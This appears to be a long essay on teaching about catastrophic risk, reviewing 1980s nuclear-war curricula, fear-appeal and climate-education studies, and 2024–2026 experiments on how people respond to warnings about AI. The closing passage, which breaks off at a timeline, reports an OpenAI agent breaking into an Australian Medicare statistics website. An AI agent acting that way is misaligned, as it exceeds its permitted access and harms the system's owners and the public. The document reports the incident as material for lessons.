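Commentary's *The Scandal of Peace Education* gives the fullest description of the lessons, quoting them at length in order to attack them. The first lesson began with a picture of a mushroom cloud and two accounts of the bombing of Hiroshima, and pupils listed what they had felt as they listened. In a later lesson they could draw rings on a map of their own city to show what a one-megaton bomb would do at each distance. The guide advised teachers to admit their own fears.

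Other lessons were about settling conflicts. Pupils considered everyday quarrels, such as one over a borrowed bicycle, and asked how each would go if the other person were a friend, an enemy or a stranger. In the dollar game, two teams bid for a dollar bill, and both the winner and the loser had to pay their bids. Once the bids passed 50 cents, the teams together owed more than a dollar. The game is a reasonable model of an arms race, because each side keeps spending to avoid losing what it has already spent.

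In another exercise, each group divided 20 tokens among the government's responsibilities. Pupils then compared their choices with a worksheet that put nine tokens, or 45%, into defence. According to Commentary, the real share was between 26% and 29%, or five to six tokens.

In the last two lessons, pupils imagined a better world, then chose something to do, such as writing to the president or setting up a table at a flea market. To persuade them that one person could matter, the unit included the story of the "Hundredth Monkey". Monkeys on a Japanese island did learn from each other to wash sweet potatoes. The story adds that when the hundredth monkey learned, the habit spread from mind to mind to almost the whole troop by that evening, but nobody observed this sudden spread.

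### The charge of indoctrination

The attacks began within weeks. Cliff Kincaid of the conservative weekly Human Events said the materials pushed children towards supporting a nuclear freeze, in which both superpowers would stop making more weapons (quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear war in the schools*). In a July 1983 speech, President Reagan condemned curriculum guides that seemed aimed at "frightening and brainwashing American schoolchildren" (Reagan Library, 1983). He didn't name the guides, but Time's *How to Anger the President* identifies "Choices" as one of the two he meant.

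Reagan was speaking to the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a smaller rival with its own reasons to criticise the association. Even so, the AFT's resolution *Teaching, Curriculum and Propaganda* makes the most careful case against the unit. It accepts that all teaching materials are biased in some way, but objects that a union with a political position was promoting lessons that taught that position. It also opposes using children as "political pawns".

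Other critics focused on details. *How Pacifist Propaganda Is Put Over on Pupils*, on the website of the conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly, objects that pupils' private journals let teachers track changes in their attitudes. Commentary points out that a fact sheet counted the Soviet citizens killed in wars but not those killed by their own government. Its comparison of the lessons to the Salem witch trials is less credible.

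"Choices" replied that its draft had been tried out in 47 classrooms and then edited to remove its political bias. It had also added more on "peace through strength", the view that a strong military prevents war. But Commentary and Schlafly's website both report that it gave a wrong defence figure, so the trials apparently didn't catch an error that anyone could have found by looking up the federal budget.

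Some supporters of disarmament were also unhappy with the new courses. The Christian Science Monitor's *More courses on nuclear issues* reports that a Stanford University survey of more than 70 peace curricula in the San Francisco area found that most presented the issues "in a context of advocacy". Randall Forsberg, a founder of the freeze movement, thought many courses "dis-educate" students by dwelling on what the weapons destroy and ignoring why governments keep them. After a visiting speaker showed slides of smiling Russians and told a class to fear Reagan instead, one 17-year-old student said the speaker was the one stereotyping.

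"Choices" told pupils to write to politicians with their own views, but that doesn't make a unit balanced if the earlier lessons argued for only one view. An AI course would have the same fault if it spent a month on Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's case and then invited students to write to Congress about a halt, or spent a month on the benefits of AI and then invited them to comment on a safety law. The Los Angeles school district moved more slowly, spending two years preparing teachers and a 211-page guide with contributions from both political sides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. Program Called First of Its Kind in U.S.*

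### What pupils feared and knew

Supporters of nuclear education said they were responding to fears that children already had, and surveys support this claim. *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War* (Beardslee, 1986) reviews a national study that surveyed more than 16,000 high school seniors each year. The share of boys who often worried about nuclear war rose from 7% in 1976 to 31% in 1982, and girls showed a similar change. "Choices" came out in 1983, so it can't have caused that rise, though it could have frightened some of the pupils who studied it.

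How much fear researchers found depended on how they asked, as it did in the surveys of AI researchers. When pupils near Chicago answered a general question about the world's problems, about a fifth mentioned nuclear issues. When 913 pupils in California rated a list of 20 worries, 58% said they were worried or very worried about nuclear war, which ranked third, behind a parent's death and bad grades.

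In the California study, 42% of pupils said that school hadn't given them enough information about nuclear war, and about half had never discussed it with their parents. They were more likely to have learned about it from television.

The most worried Californians scored higher on self-esteem and were more hopeful that people could prevent a war. In Toronto, the fearful students were more likely to think they could influence politics, while those who said they had no fear expressed the most helplessness. These are only correlations, and worry may lead people to get involved, or children from politically active families may both worry more and feel more capable.

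Nobody had shown that the nuclear threat caused serious psychological harm, but Beardslee found that no large study had tried to. Almost no research examined the effects of the lessons. Education Week (1986) reports that David Grossman and Hans Weiler of Stanford found pupils learned more about nuclear issues where teachers encouraged discussion. *Nuclear war anxiety and education*, a student thesis by Albert, compared junior high pupils who had taken a class on nuclear war with others who hadn't, and found no general difference in optimism, hope or powerlessness. This is weak evidence, but it counts slightly against both the critics' fear that such lessons terrify children and the teachers' hope that they reassure them.

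Much better evidence came four decades later, when Littenberg-Tobias, Jordan and Bukzin (2026) reported a randomised trial in *Nuclear Weapons and Security Policy*. Nine American high school teachers taught a new unit lasting two to three weeks to some of their classes and the usual Cold War lessons to the others, with 25 classes in all. Pupils who took the new unit ended up 0.80 standard deviations ahead in knowledge, which means that the average pupil among them did better than about 79% of the other group. Their confidence that they could campaign on nuclear policy also grew more, by 0.33 standard deviations. But they were no more interested in the subject than the other pupils, and no more likely to plan to act on it.

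The knowledge gain may overstate the unit's effect, because the broadcaster GBH made the materials, ran the trial and wrote a test on what the materials covered. The trial also didn't measure fear. Still, the confidence result is encouraging, since learning how large the danger is could easily have made pupils feel less able to act. A teacher could adapt one of the test questions for AI. Pupils chose whether owning nuclear weapons makes a country safer or less safe, and earned marks for giving two pieces of evidence, whichever side they took.

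### When does a frightening message work?

Kim Witte, a communication researcher, proposed an explanation in 1992 called the extended parallel process model. In this model, people who hear a warning first judge how bad the threat would be and whether it could happen to them. If the threat seems small or remote, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they then judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended response works and whether they can carry it out.

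People who see both a serious threat and an effective response try to deal with the danger, while those who see no effective response try to deal with their fear instead, for example by changing the subject or deciding that the experts are exaggerating. By this account, the map with rings was a risky exercise, because it made the threat seem severe and personal to 13-year-olds who had good reason to doubt that a letter to the White House would prevent a Soviet attack.

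Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues tested this and other theories in 2015 by combining 248 samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 people in total. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by 0.29 standard deviations compared with a control group. Messages that also told people they could do something effective had about twice the effect of those that didn't (0.43 against 0.21). Frightening messages worked better for actions people take once than for those they have to repeat.

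The results support Witte's claim that efficacy helps, but, contrary to his theory, warnings that offered no effective response still worked to some extent. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions under which frightening people backfired. An earlier analysis by Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues, published in 2013, came closer to Witte's view. It covered a much smaller set of experiments that varied both threat and efficacy, and found that threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high.

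The two analyses reach different conclusions about whether fear alone is useless, but both support showing people how to respond. Neither is much of a guide to teaching. Most of the experiments concerned health, where the communicator usually knew what people should do, such as get vaccinated. The experiments also measured persuasion, and a message that persuades people of a real danger may persuade them equally well of an imaginary one.

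A sense of efficacy can also be false. Beardslee describes a study in which three-quarters of the Soviet children were optimistic about preventing a nuclear war, compared with a quarter of the American children. Nearly all the Soviet children had taken part in official peace education. They came from two summer camps, so the figures are rough, but children living under a dictatorship surely did not have three times as much influence over nuclear policy as American children. The Hundredth Monkey also encouraged a false sense of efficacy. A teacher could have used a true story instead, such as how public alarm over radioactive fallout helped build support for the 1963 treaty restricting nuclear tests.

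### Climate change and divided experts in arithmetic

Knowledge may not be a more reliable teacher than fear. In 2012, Dan Kahan and colleagues reported a survey of 1,540 American adults that measured their general knowledge of science and skill with numbers, then asked how serious a risk climate change was. People who scored higher were very slightly less worried on average, but the larger effect was that they were more divided. High scorers were more worried than low scorers among people who favoured equality and collective action, and less worried among those who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom.

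Kahan argues that being wrong about the climate does an individual almost no harm, since one person's opinion won't change the temperature, but disagreeing with friends can do a lot. People who are good with evidence are then better at finding reasons to believe what their group believes. Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff, who was one of the researchers behind the radon brochures, later found that educated Americans were similarly divided over human evolution and stem cell research, but found little division over genetically modified food or nanotechnology.

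Critics point out that Kahan's survey couldn't show that learning science causes division, because it compared different people at one time. It also tested knowledge of general science instead of the climate. When Michael Ranney and Dav Clark gave Americans a 400-word explanation of how greenhouse gases trap heat, readers became more willing to accept that the planet is warming, and the gap between liberals and conservatives didn't widen. A short explanation of the mechanism can apparently increase acceptance without increasing division, which a high score in general science doesn't do.

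In a controlled study in North Carolina, Danielle Lawson and colleagues (2019) compared families whose children, aged 10 to 14, followed a new climate curriculum with families whose children had ordinary lessons. The new curriculum used local examples and a practical project, and pupils interviewed a parent about changes in the weather. Their parents became more concerned about climate change than the other parents did, and the effect was strongest among fathers and conservatives, who had been the least concerned.

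This result is hopeful for anyone who thinks politics makes climate teaching pointless, but it also makes the old complaint about "Choices" more serious. That unit asked pupils whether adults could learn about nuclear war from young people, and the North Carolina study suggests that parents do learn from their children, even across political lines. Errors or bias in a lesson may therefore spread beyond the classroom. Raising concern is also a poor measure of success for a course on AI, because the evidence doesn't show how concerned a well-informed person should be.

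AI is not yet as partisan in the United States as climate change. In the AP-NORC poll, majorities of both Democrats and Republicans thought it was developing too fast. Teachers may therefore find the mechanisms easier to explain now than after the parties have taken opposing positions.

### Letters from the future

Many communicators believe people neglect climate change because it feels far away. "Psychological distance" is psychologists' term for how remote something seems in time, place, social connection or likelihood. The theory is that people picture an event in concrete detail when it seems near, which makes them readier to act on it. Two papers published in 2026 describe experiments that used AI to make distant risks feel closer.

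In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) had 1,654 American parents each read about two versions of 2050, one in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it hadn't. Some read a factual report. Others read AI-written letters in the voice of a stranger living in 2050, or of their own child, using the child's name and other details.

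Both kinds of letter increased empathy with people living in 2050, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policies or made parents noticeably more likely to give a 50-cent bonus to a charity that plants trees. The letters from a parent's own child did no better than those from a stranger. Parents who read a letter also rated the good future as less likely than parents who read the report did, perhaps because the vivid writing made them realize how much would have to go right. The difference was 0.42 points on a seven-point scale for the stranger's letters and 0.30 for the child's.

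The comparison has a weakness, because Powdthavee and colleagues analysed only parents who had opened both scenarios. That left 659 in the report group but 515 and 480 in the letter groups, so some less patient readers may have dropped out of the letter groups. This would probably make the letters look more effective than they were, which makes the lack of any effect on policy support more convincing.

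In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people help write a story about their own life under some policy. Participants described their circumstances, an AI system began the story, and they continued it, accepting or rejecting the system's suggestions. One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about a 14-month wait for a medical specialist after cuts to science funding. The other, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites. Comparison groups read a vignette (a short story written by experts) or used the system to write about something unrelated.

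| Effect of co-writing, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Felt closeness, compared with the vignette | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Felt closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with the vignette | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

The effect on closeness was consistent, while the effect on attitudes was small for one topic and substantial for the other. Fewer people may have made up their minds about satellites, and in the science experiment the people least familiar with the topic changed most. But Ashkinaze and colleagues measured attitudes with different questions in the two experiments, so the topic may not explain the whole gap. The science vignette was about a girl whose cancer had been cured, so it differed from the co-written stories in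 subject as well as format.

Writing may work better than reading because people supply their own reasons. In a 2024 experiment in 63 countries, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues found that writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised support for climate policy by only 2.6%, but this was more than any other method they tried. None of the methods increased people's effort on a task that paid for planting trees.

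The success of co-writing is also a reason for caution in a course on AI, because someone who has just written about losing their savings to a rogue agent may feel that it could easily happen, whether or not it could. A teacher who uses such a story should have students examine its steps afterwards. If the story depends on five steps, and the class gives each a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the whole story has a chance of only 0.7⁵, or about 17%, although every step seemed likely. This calculation can also lead students to underestimate the risk of the disaster if they forget that it might happen in other ways.

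### What carries over to AI

The worst outcomes from AI have no precedent, and experts still disagree about whether the proposed mechanism for them would work at all. A war between the superpowers had no precedent either, and experts disagreed about its consequences, but nobody doubted that the weapons worked. Pupils could study what had happened at Hiroshima, and scientists knew from tests how far a bomb's blast and heat would reach. Climate scientists can compare their forecasts with measured temperatures every year.

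This rules out the most emotional methods for teaching the worst outcomes. There is no AI equivalent of a survivor's account, and a map with rings around the student's home would be guesswork. Teachers can be vivid about harms that have occurred, such as fraud with a cloned voice. They can also use a disaster that didn't involve advanced AI. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers. Students could trace which services stopped within an hour and which took days to recover, then discuss what would have been different if someone had caused the crash deliberately.

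The advice to pair a threat with a response does apply to AI, but it is harder to follow. A doctor who warns about smoking knows that quitting helps, whereas the three camps disagree about whether the right response to AI is an international halt, a more resilient society or resistance to harmful systems now. If a teacher presents one of these as the effective response, the course has the same problem as "Choices".

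The teacher can instead show students actions that people in different camps could take, and say how much each can achieve.

| Action | What it helps with | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Stop an AI agent from paying, sending or deleting without approval | Errors by an agent the student uses | Other people's agents |
| Call back on a known number before acting on an urgent request for money | Fraud with cloned voices | The criminals can try someone else |
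| Ask an employer who can stop a system, and practise doing it | Weak supervision at work | Faults in the system itself |
| Report a serious failure to the developer or a regulator | Faults that could harm others | Somebody still has to fix them |
| Comment on a proposed law, or question a candidate about AI | Decisions for the whole of society | One voice rarely decides the result |

The first action takes a minute and needs doing only once for each agent, and warnings are best at prompting actions of this kind. It will not prevent human extinction, and a teacher who implies that it might is misleading students, as the story about monkeys did. When a student asks what one person can do about the worst outcomes, the teacher should say that one person can do very little alone but can join others in arguing for or against a halt. The teacher should mark letters on either side by the same standard.

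## Experiments on what people learn from warnings about AI

Most experiments on frightening messages have been about health, but since 2024 researchers have also tested warnings about AI. Any teacher who spends a week on extinction is likely to hear the complaint that the topic makes people care less about the harm AI does now. One of the AI experiments began with this complaint, which the editors of Nature made in 2023. According to *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to their editorial, they urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

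### Does talk of extinction distract people?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three online experiments run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain, and the third had 4,800 participants in the United States.

One group of participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with the opening lines of the article. A second group read five about present harms such as bias, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, but Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times so that the topic would differ between groups but the quality of the writing would not.

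Participants then rated what AI is capable of causing, how likely that is to happen within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table shows the effect of reading about extinction. "Could be chance" means that the result was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of hypotheses they were testing.

| Rating | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
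|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (first) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (first) | +0.12, could be chance |
| Likelihood of present harm | 1–10 | +0.36 (second), could be chance | +0.07, could be chance |
| Impact of present harm | 1–10 | −0.42 (second), borderline | +0.11, could be chance |

The effect on existential harm is real but small. A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one reader in four moving up a single step. The last three rows contain only one negative value, which disappeared in the third experiment, so there is little sign that the headlines distracted people from present harms. Even after reading about extinction, people still rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

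Hoes stated the result more carefully than the paper's title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she says that discussing long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of attention to present problems. On social media she was less careful and called the long-term risks "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a blog post from the side that takes the risk of extinction seriously, objects to that phrase but accepts the finding. It also points out that any bias Hoes had would have been against the people her result helped.

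Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who have made the distraction argument themselves, could reply that ratings of worry are the wrong place to look for distraction, because a participant can raise one rating without lowering another. A course, however, has a fixed number of weeks. If a teacher adds a second week on extinction and drops the one on biased software, the students may stay just as worried about bias, but they won't learn how it happens. Space on a newspaper's front page and money in a research budget are limited in the same way. Participants in the first two experiments also ranked the risks, which is closer to a real choice, but they still didn't have to give anything up.

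Reading five headlines in one afternoon is also a poor approximation of following the news for years. To test the argument properly, researchers would have to study the people who make the choices, for example by asking teachers to divide 14 weeks among a list of topics after reading one set of headlines or the other.

### Does it matter whether AI "thinks"?

Teachers also worry about wording that makes AI sound human. Under the European school framework, pupils should avoid phrases such as "AI thinks", and Bender has criticised the word "hallucination" because it suggests that a chatbot perceives things. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such language changes what people believe.

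The participants, all in the United States, answered questions about AI before and after reading a packet of seven or eight pages. The packets explained either language models or recommendation systems (the software that suggests films and products), and each came in two versions. One version stated that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

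Hou and colleagues analysed their results with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of an effect means the data are ten times as probable if the effect exists as if it doesn't. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can also support the conclusion that there is no effect. Hou and colleagues looked at 13 outcomes, including who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people will lose control of it and whether it will replace doctors. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the Bayes factors favoured no difference between the versions for 12 outcomes and were inconclusive for the other.

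A teacher who accidentally says that a model "decided" something therefore probably does little harm. But the participants read for less than an hour, and hearing such language every day for years could have a larger effect. The questions were also mostly about opinions, so the experiment wouldn't have detected it if learning to say "the model produced" instead of "the model thought" helped pupils understand the technology better.

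### Ninety-seven readers of a "Doomsday" packet

Hou and colleagues also checked whether a single session could change anyone's mind by giving a fifth group extracts from three published articles about catastrophic risks from AI. One suggested that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. After they removed people who did badly on a reading test, 815 people remained across the five groups, including 97 who had read this "Doomsday" packet.

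The 97 people who read the packet about catastrophe took a worse view of AI's effect on society afterwards (Bayes factor 147,324) and had less faith in safety testing (Bayes factor 36.87). Surprisingly, given the packet's subject, their views on loss of control showed no clear change. Perhaps there were too few readers to detect a change, or perhaps the articles described disasters without explaining how people would lose control.

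Hou and colleagues compared each reader's answers before and after the packet, without a control group. For safety testing and loss of control, they also used different questions the second time, and everyone got the questions in the same order. If the later questions about testing invited more doubt, trust would seem to fall even among people who had read nothing. The question about AI's effect on society was the same both times, so that result is more convincing.

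It is also hard to say whether the readers' lower trust in tests was an improvement, because some may have gone from trusting tests too much to thinking them useless. The survey measured how much people trusted tests, but not their reasons.

### An evening with Nate Soares

On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard University for about 13 minutes about the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, including that models trained on human writing may be better at understanding human values. The audience asked questions for about another 13 minutes.

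Kestin and Soares report a survey from that evening in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Of about 180 people in the room, 89 answered both before and after. They estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, assuming nobody does much to restrain the companies developing it. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most (54) didn't change their answer, while 29 raised it and six lowered it.

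| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing at all. The changes are approximate because people chose a range, such as 20–40%, and Kestin and Soares used its midpoint. Someone who went from 39% to 41% therefore counts as having moved 20 points.

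The audience was atypical. People had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their mean estimate beforehand was about three times that of the AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Only four of the 89 were undergraduates.

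After an hour with a speaker, some people may also give the answer they think he wants, even in an anonymous poll. The speaker co-wrote the paper. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and social pressure, and anyone can watch the recording, but it would be better if someone with no part in the event had run the survey.

Confidence also rose, by 0.30 points on a five-point scale for the whole group and by 0.80 for people who had heard only a little beforehand. People who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. But a fluent speaker can make people more confident of something false. Researchers have argued for years about the chance of extinction, so a newcomer who feels much more confident in their estimate after an hour may have learned less than one who leaves confused.

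The pattern in the table could be simply because newcomers were hearing strong arguments for the first time, while the others had already taken them into account. If so, the others should have arrived with higher estimates than the newcomers, but they didn't. Perhaps the effect of such a talk fades, or the newcomers who came were unusually worried to begin with. A second survey in the summer could have helped to decide between these explanations.

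### How to tell learning from persuasion

Suppose three students each raise their estimate of the chance of extinction from 20% to 40% after a lecture. One understands why a system with a badly chosen goal might resist correction. Another can't explain the argument but trusts the lecturer, and the third has guessed what the lecturer wants to hear. A survey of opinions would show the same change for all three, and no change for a fourth student who understood the argument best, found a weak step in it and stayed at 20%.

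A teacher with a large class could separate these cases with an experiment. Every student reads extracts of equal length from Yudkowsky and Soares's book and from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay on AI as a normal technology. The teacher tosses a coin to decide which one each student reads first. Students give an estimate under a code name at the start, after each text and six weeks later. Someone other than the teacher collects the answers.

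Students also take a knowledge test at the start, after the second text and after six weeks. The best questions ask them to go beyond the texts, for example by explaining which step of one argument the other side rejects, or predicting what each side would say about an AI agent that has worked for a year without an accident. Markers shouldn't know which text each student read first.

A third group, for comparison, reads about the history of computing instead and gets the two texts after the final test.

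The table shows invented results from two classes, with knowledge scores out of 12.

| | Start | After first text | After both texts | Six weeks later | Knowledge at start | Knowledge after six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, warning first | 20% | 40% | 15% | 20% | 5 | 5 |
| Class A, reply first | 20% | 10% | 37% | 21% | 5 | 5 |
| Class B, warning first | 20% | 35% | 25% | 25% | 5 | 9 |
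| Class B, reply first | 20% | 14% | 27% | 26% | 5 | 9 |

A teacher who compared only the average estimates before and after the reading would see the same rise in both classes, from 20% to 26%, about as much as at Harvard. But students in Class A learned nothing. They agreed with whichever text they read last, and six weeks later their estimates were back where they started. In Class B, the order of the texts hardly mattered, and students still remembered the arguments six weeks later. Class B would have been just as successful if its estimates had settled at 12%.

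Results from small classes are hard to interpret. If students' estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, two groups of 40 will typically differ by about 5.6 points by chance (25 × √(2/40)). The 22-point gap in Class A is much too large to be chance, but the two-point gap in Class B could easily be. If the gap were eight points, the teacher couldn't tell, and would have to repeat the experiment the following year and combine the results.

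Neither text puts present harms first. A teacher could add an extract from Bender and Hanna's book, which does, but three texts can be read in six orders, so the class would need to be much larger.

### Messages that make people act

Campaigners test warnings for a different reason. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wanted to know which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a politician. They believe that AI could cause human extinction and that governments won't act without public pressure. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

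Each person saw four of the messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, 15 times. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages, unlike the rating scales in the Zurich experiments. People found messages about jobs most compelling, followed by messages about children, and existential risk came last. Among people aged 18 to 24, the age of most students, existential risk came fourth out of six.

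The scores are relative, so they can't show that warnings about extinction have no effect. Even if all 18 messages had made people eager to act, one would still have ranked last. Participants also didn't have to sign anything. And with only three messages per theme, one unpopular message can lower a theme's score. That happened to mental health, where people disliked a line about an AI therapist that had made someone doubt reality.

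Trippenbach and colleagues overstate their case when they suggest that much of the public may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with warnings about extinction, because five headlines slightly changed the Zurich participants' ratings. The two results are compatible, since people can come to think a danger is more likely without wanting to write to a politician about it.

A teacher shouldn't choose topics from this ranking. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend talking about jobs and children partly because those subjects would build demand for rules that also reduce the more extreme risks. That may be good campaigning, but students deserve to know why their teacher has chosen a topic. The paper also discusses news reports that linked a teenager's suicide to a chatbot. They say such stories make these deaths seem more common than they may be, and help make AI a political issue however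 common the deaths are. A teacher who uses the same story should also present whatever is known about how often such deaths happen.

Students who read the paper could examine how its aim shaped what it measured. The question "Which message would make you act?" has no wrong answer, so the test could not detect whether a message had misled someone.

### What people learn from a balanced briefing

Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford University in the 1980s, come closer to teaching. *DeliberationBench* (2026) explains that researchers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to talk in small groups and question experts who disagree. The researchers then survey the participants again. In earlier polls on other subjects, participants often learned something and changed their minds, and on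 complicated policy questions they sometimes became less polarised.

Meta has organised several such polls on AI with Stanford. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes one held in October 2023 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Over a weekend, 1,545 people discussed how chatbots should behave, and another 1,108 only answered the surveys. In another poll, in November 2025, 319 Americans discussed AI glasses, which can record what the wearer sees (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). Both polls included a multiple-choice test. The table gives the share of Americans who answered correctly.

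| Question | 2023, before | 2023, after | 2025, before | 2025, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What "frontier AI" is | – | – | 51% | 79% |
| What a chatbot's "hallucinations" are | 34% | 50% | 38% | 55% |
| How chatbots work | 30% | 37% | – | – |
| How AI models learn | – | – | 40% | 47% |
| What data language models use | 20% | 24% | 12% | 13% |

People learned what words mean much more easily than they learned how the technology works. In Brazil, the share who could say how chatbots work fell slightly, from 38% to 37%. Chang and colleagues also found that scores on many questions rose as fewer people answered "don't know", so people seem to have filled gaps in their knowledge more than they corrected mistakes. That is discouraging for a teacher who wants to correct a mistaken belief, such as that a chatbot copies its answers from a database. If a weekend of briefings and discussion has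 so little effect, one lecture on how chatbots are trained probably won't change that belief.

Opinions changed more than knowledge did. In 2025 the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose from 38% to 47%. Their understanding of how AI works barely improved, so it can't be the main reason for this change. They may have learned of other uses for AI, or enjoyed the event. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab gives no control group figures for this question or the knowledge test, so taking the survey twice could account for some of both changes.

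The participants came to like the technology more but also wanted firmer limits on it, so they seem to have exercised some judgement. Opposition to glasses that record whenever the AI chooses rose from 55% to 73%, and the share who wanted no rules for AI glasses in public fell from 36% to 24%. Participants didn't need to know how a model learns in order to decide that strangers shouldn't film them without asking.

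Meta sells AI glasses, so it had an interest in the result. An advisory committee checked the briefing materials for the 2025 poll, but a fifth of the participants agreed that the software running the discussions sometimes tried to influence the group. A sponsor can also influence a poll by choosing the subject. The participants discussed who should decide how people use the glasses, but had no chance to say whether a company should be free to release a dangerous model.

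Other deliberations have dealt with particular uses of AI. In *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024) had people discuss the use of AI in decisions about settling refugees, moving people from welfare into work, and granting parole. Using a control group, they found that people who had learned about these uses became more supportive of them. Bender and Hanna would ask whether the briefing included anyone whom such a system had treated unfairly. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll about a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people in areas such as jobs, health care and housing.

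The "Doomsday" packet was about catastrophe, while the Stanford briefings were mostly about products and services. The subject may explain the difference in results, so they don't show that warnings frighten people and balanced briefings calm them down. A citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland, also in November 2025, reached a more urgent conclusion. Its report, from the EPFL AI Center, says that AI may be developing too fast for politics and calls on governments to act without delay. None of these Stanford polls was about extinction, so we can't tell from them what a representative group would think of that danger after hearing a fair account of all three camps.

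The poll most useful to a teacher was about AI agents. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India took part in a forum that Stanford ran with Meta, Microsoft and other companies. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier tasks with safeguards, such as a person approving each action before it is final. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that participants consistently wanted to be told when they were dealing with an agent.

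A class could usefully discuss whether a person's approval makes an AI agent safe enough, because people often approve things without checking them. Students could vote on whether an agent should be allowed to pay a hospital's bills if an employee approves every payment. They would then read some of the research on this problem (automation bias), question an accountant and a software developer, and vote again. Those who still vote yes should have to state how many payments one employee may approve in an hour.

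## Two news reports of 2026 worked through as lessons

Most people will hear about the next AI incident on a phone, with no briefing materials and no expert to question. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford University watched 10 historians, 10 professional fact checkers and 25 undergraduates judge unfamiliar websites. The historians and students tended to stay on the page, where an official-looking logo or web address often misled them. The fact checkers soon opened new tabs to see what others said about the people behind the site, a practice Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading.

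Teenagers can learn to do the same. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg et al., 2022) describes a field study in the high schools of one urban district. Teachers gave six 50-minute lessons on lateral reading in the district's required government course. Compared with 228 similar students in ordinary government classes, the 271 who took the lessons improved significantly more at judging whether online material was credible.

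The researchers matched the two groups instead of assigning classes at random, so differences between teachers may explain part of the gain. It is also easier to check a source in a test than in daily life. But the lessons took only five hours, and the students needed no technical knowledge.

Lateral reading helps students decide whom to trust, but it helps less when a trustworthy organisation publishes an accurate number and readers draw the wrong conclusion from it. Students therefore need practice in both judging sources and interpreting accurate numbers, and two news stories from 2026 provide it.

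### First lesson: an AI agent and a Medicare website

The class starts with a headline from SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Medicare is Australia's public health insurance system, and Anthony Albanese is the prime minister. Before reading on, students write down what they think the agent took. Some will probably write "patients' records".

Each group then gets a different source and adds what it finds to a shared timeline. The most detailed source is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The dates below are Australian, except for the date of OpenAI's apology.

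| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent breaks into a website that publishes Medicare statistics |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency in charge |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public |
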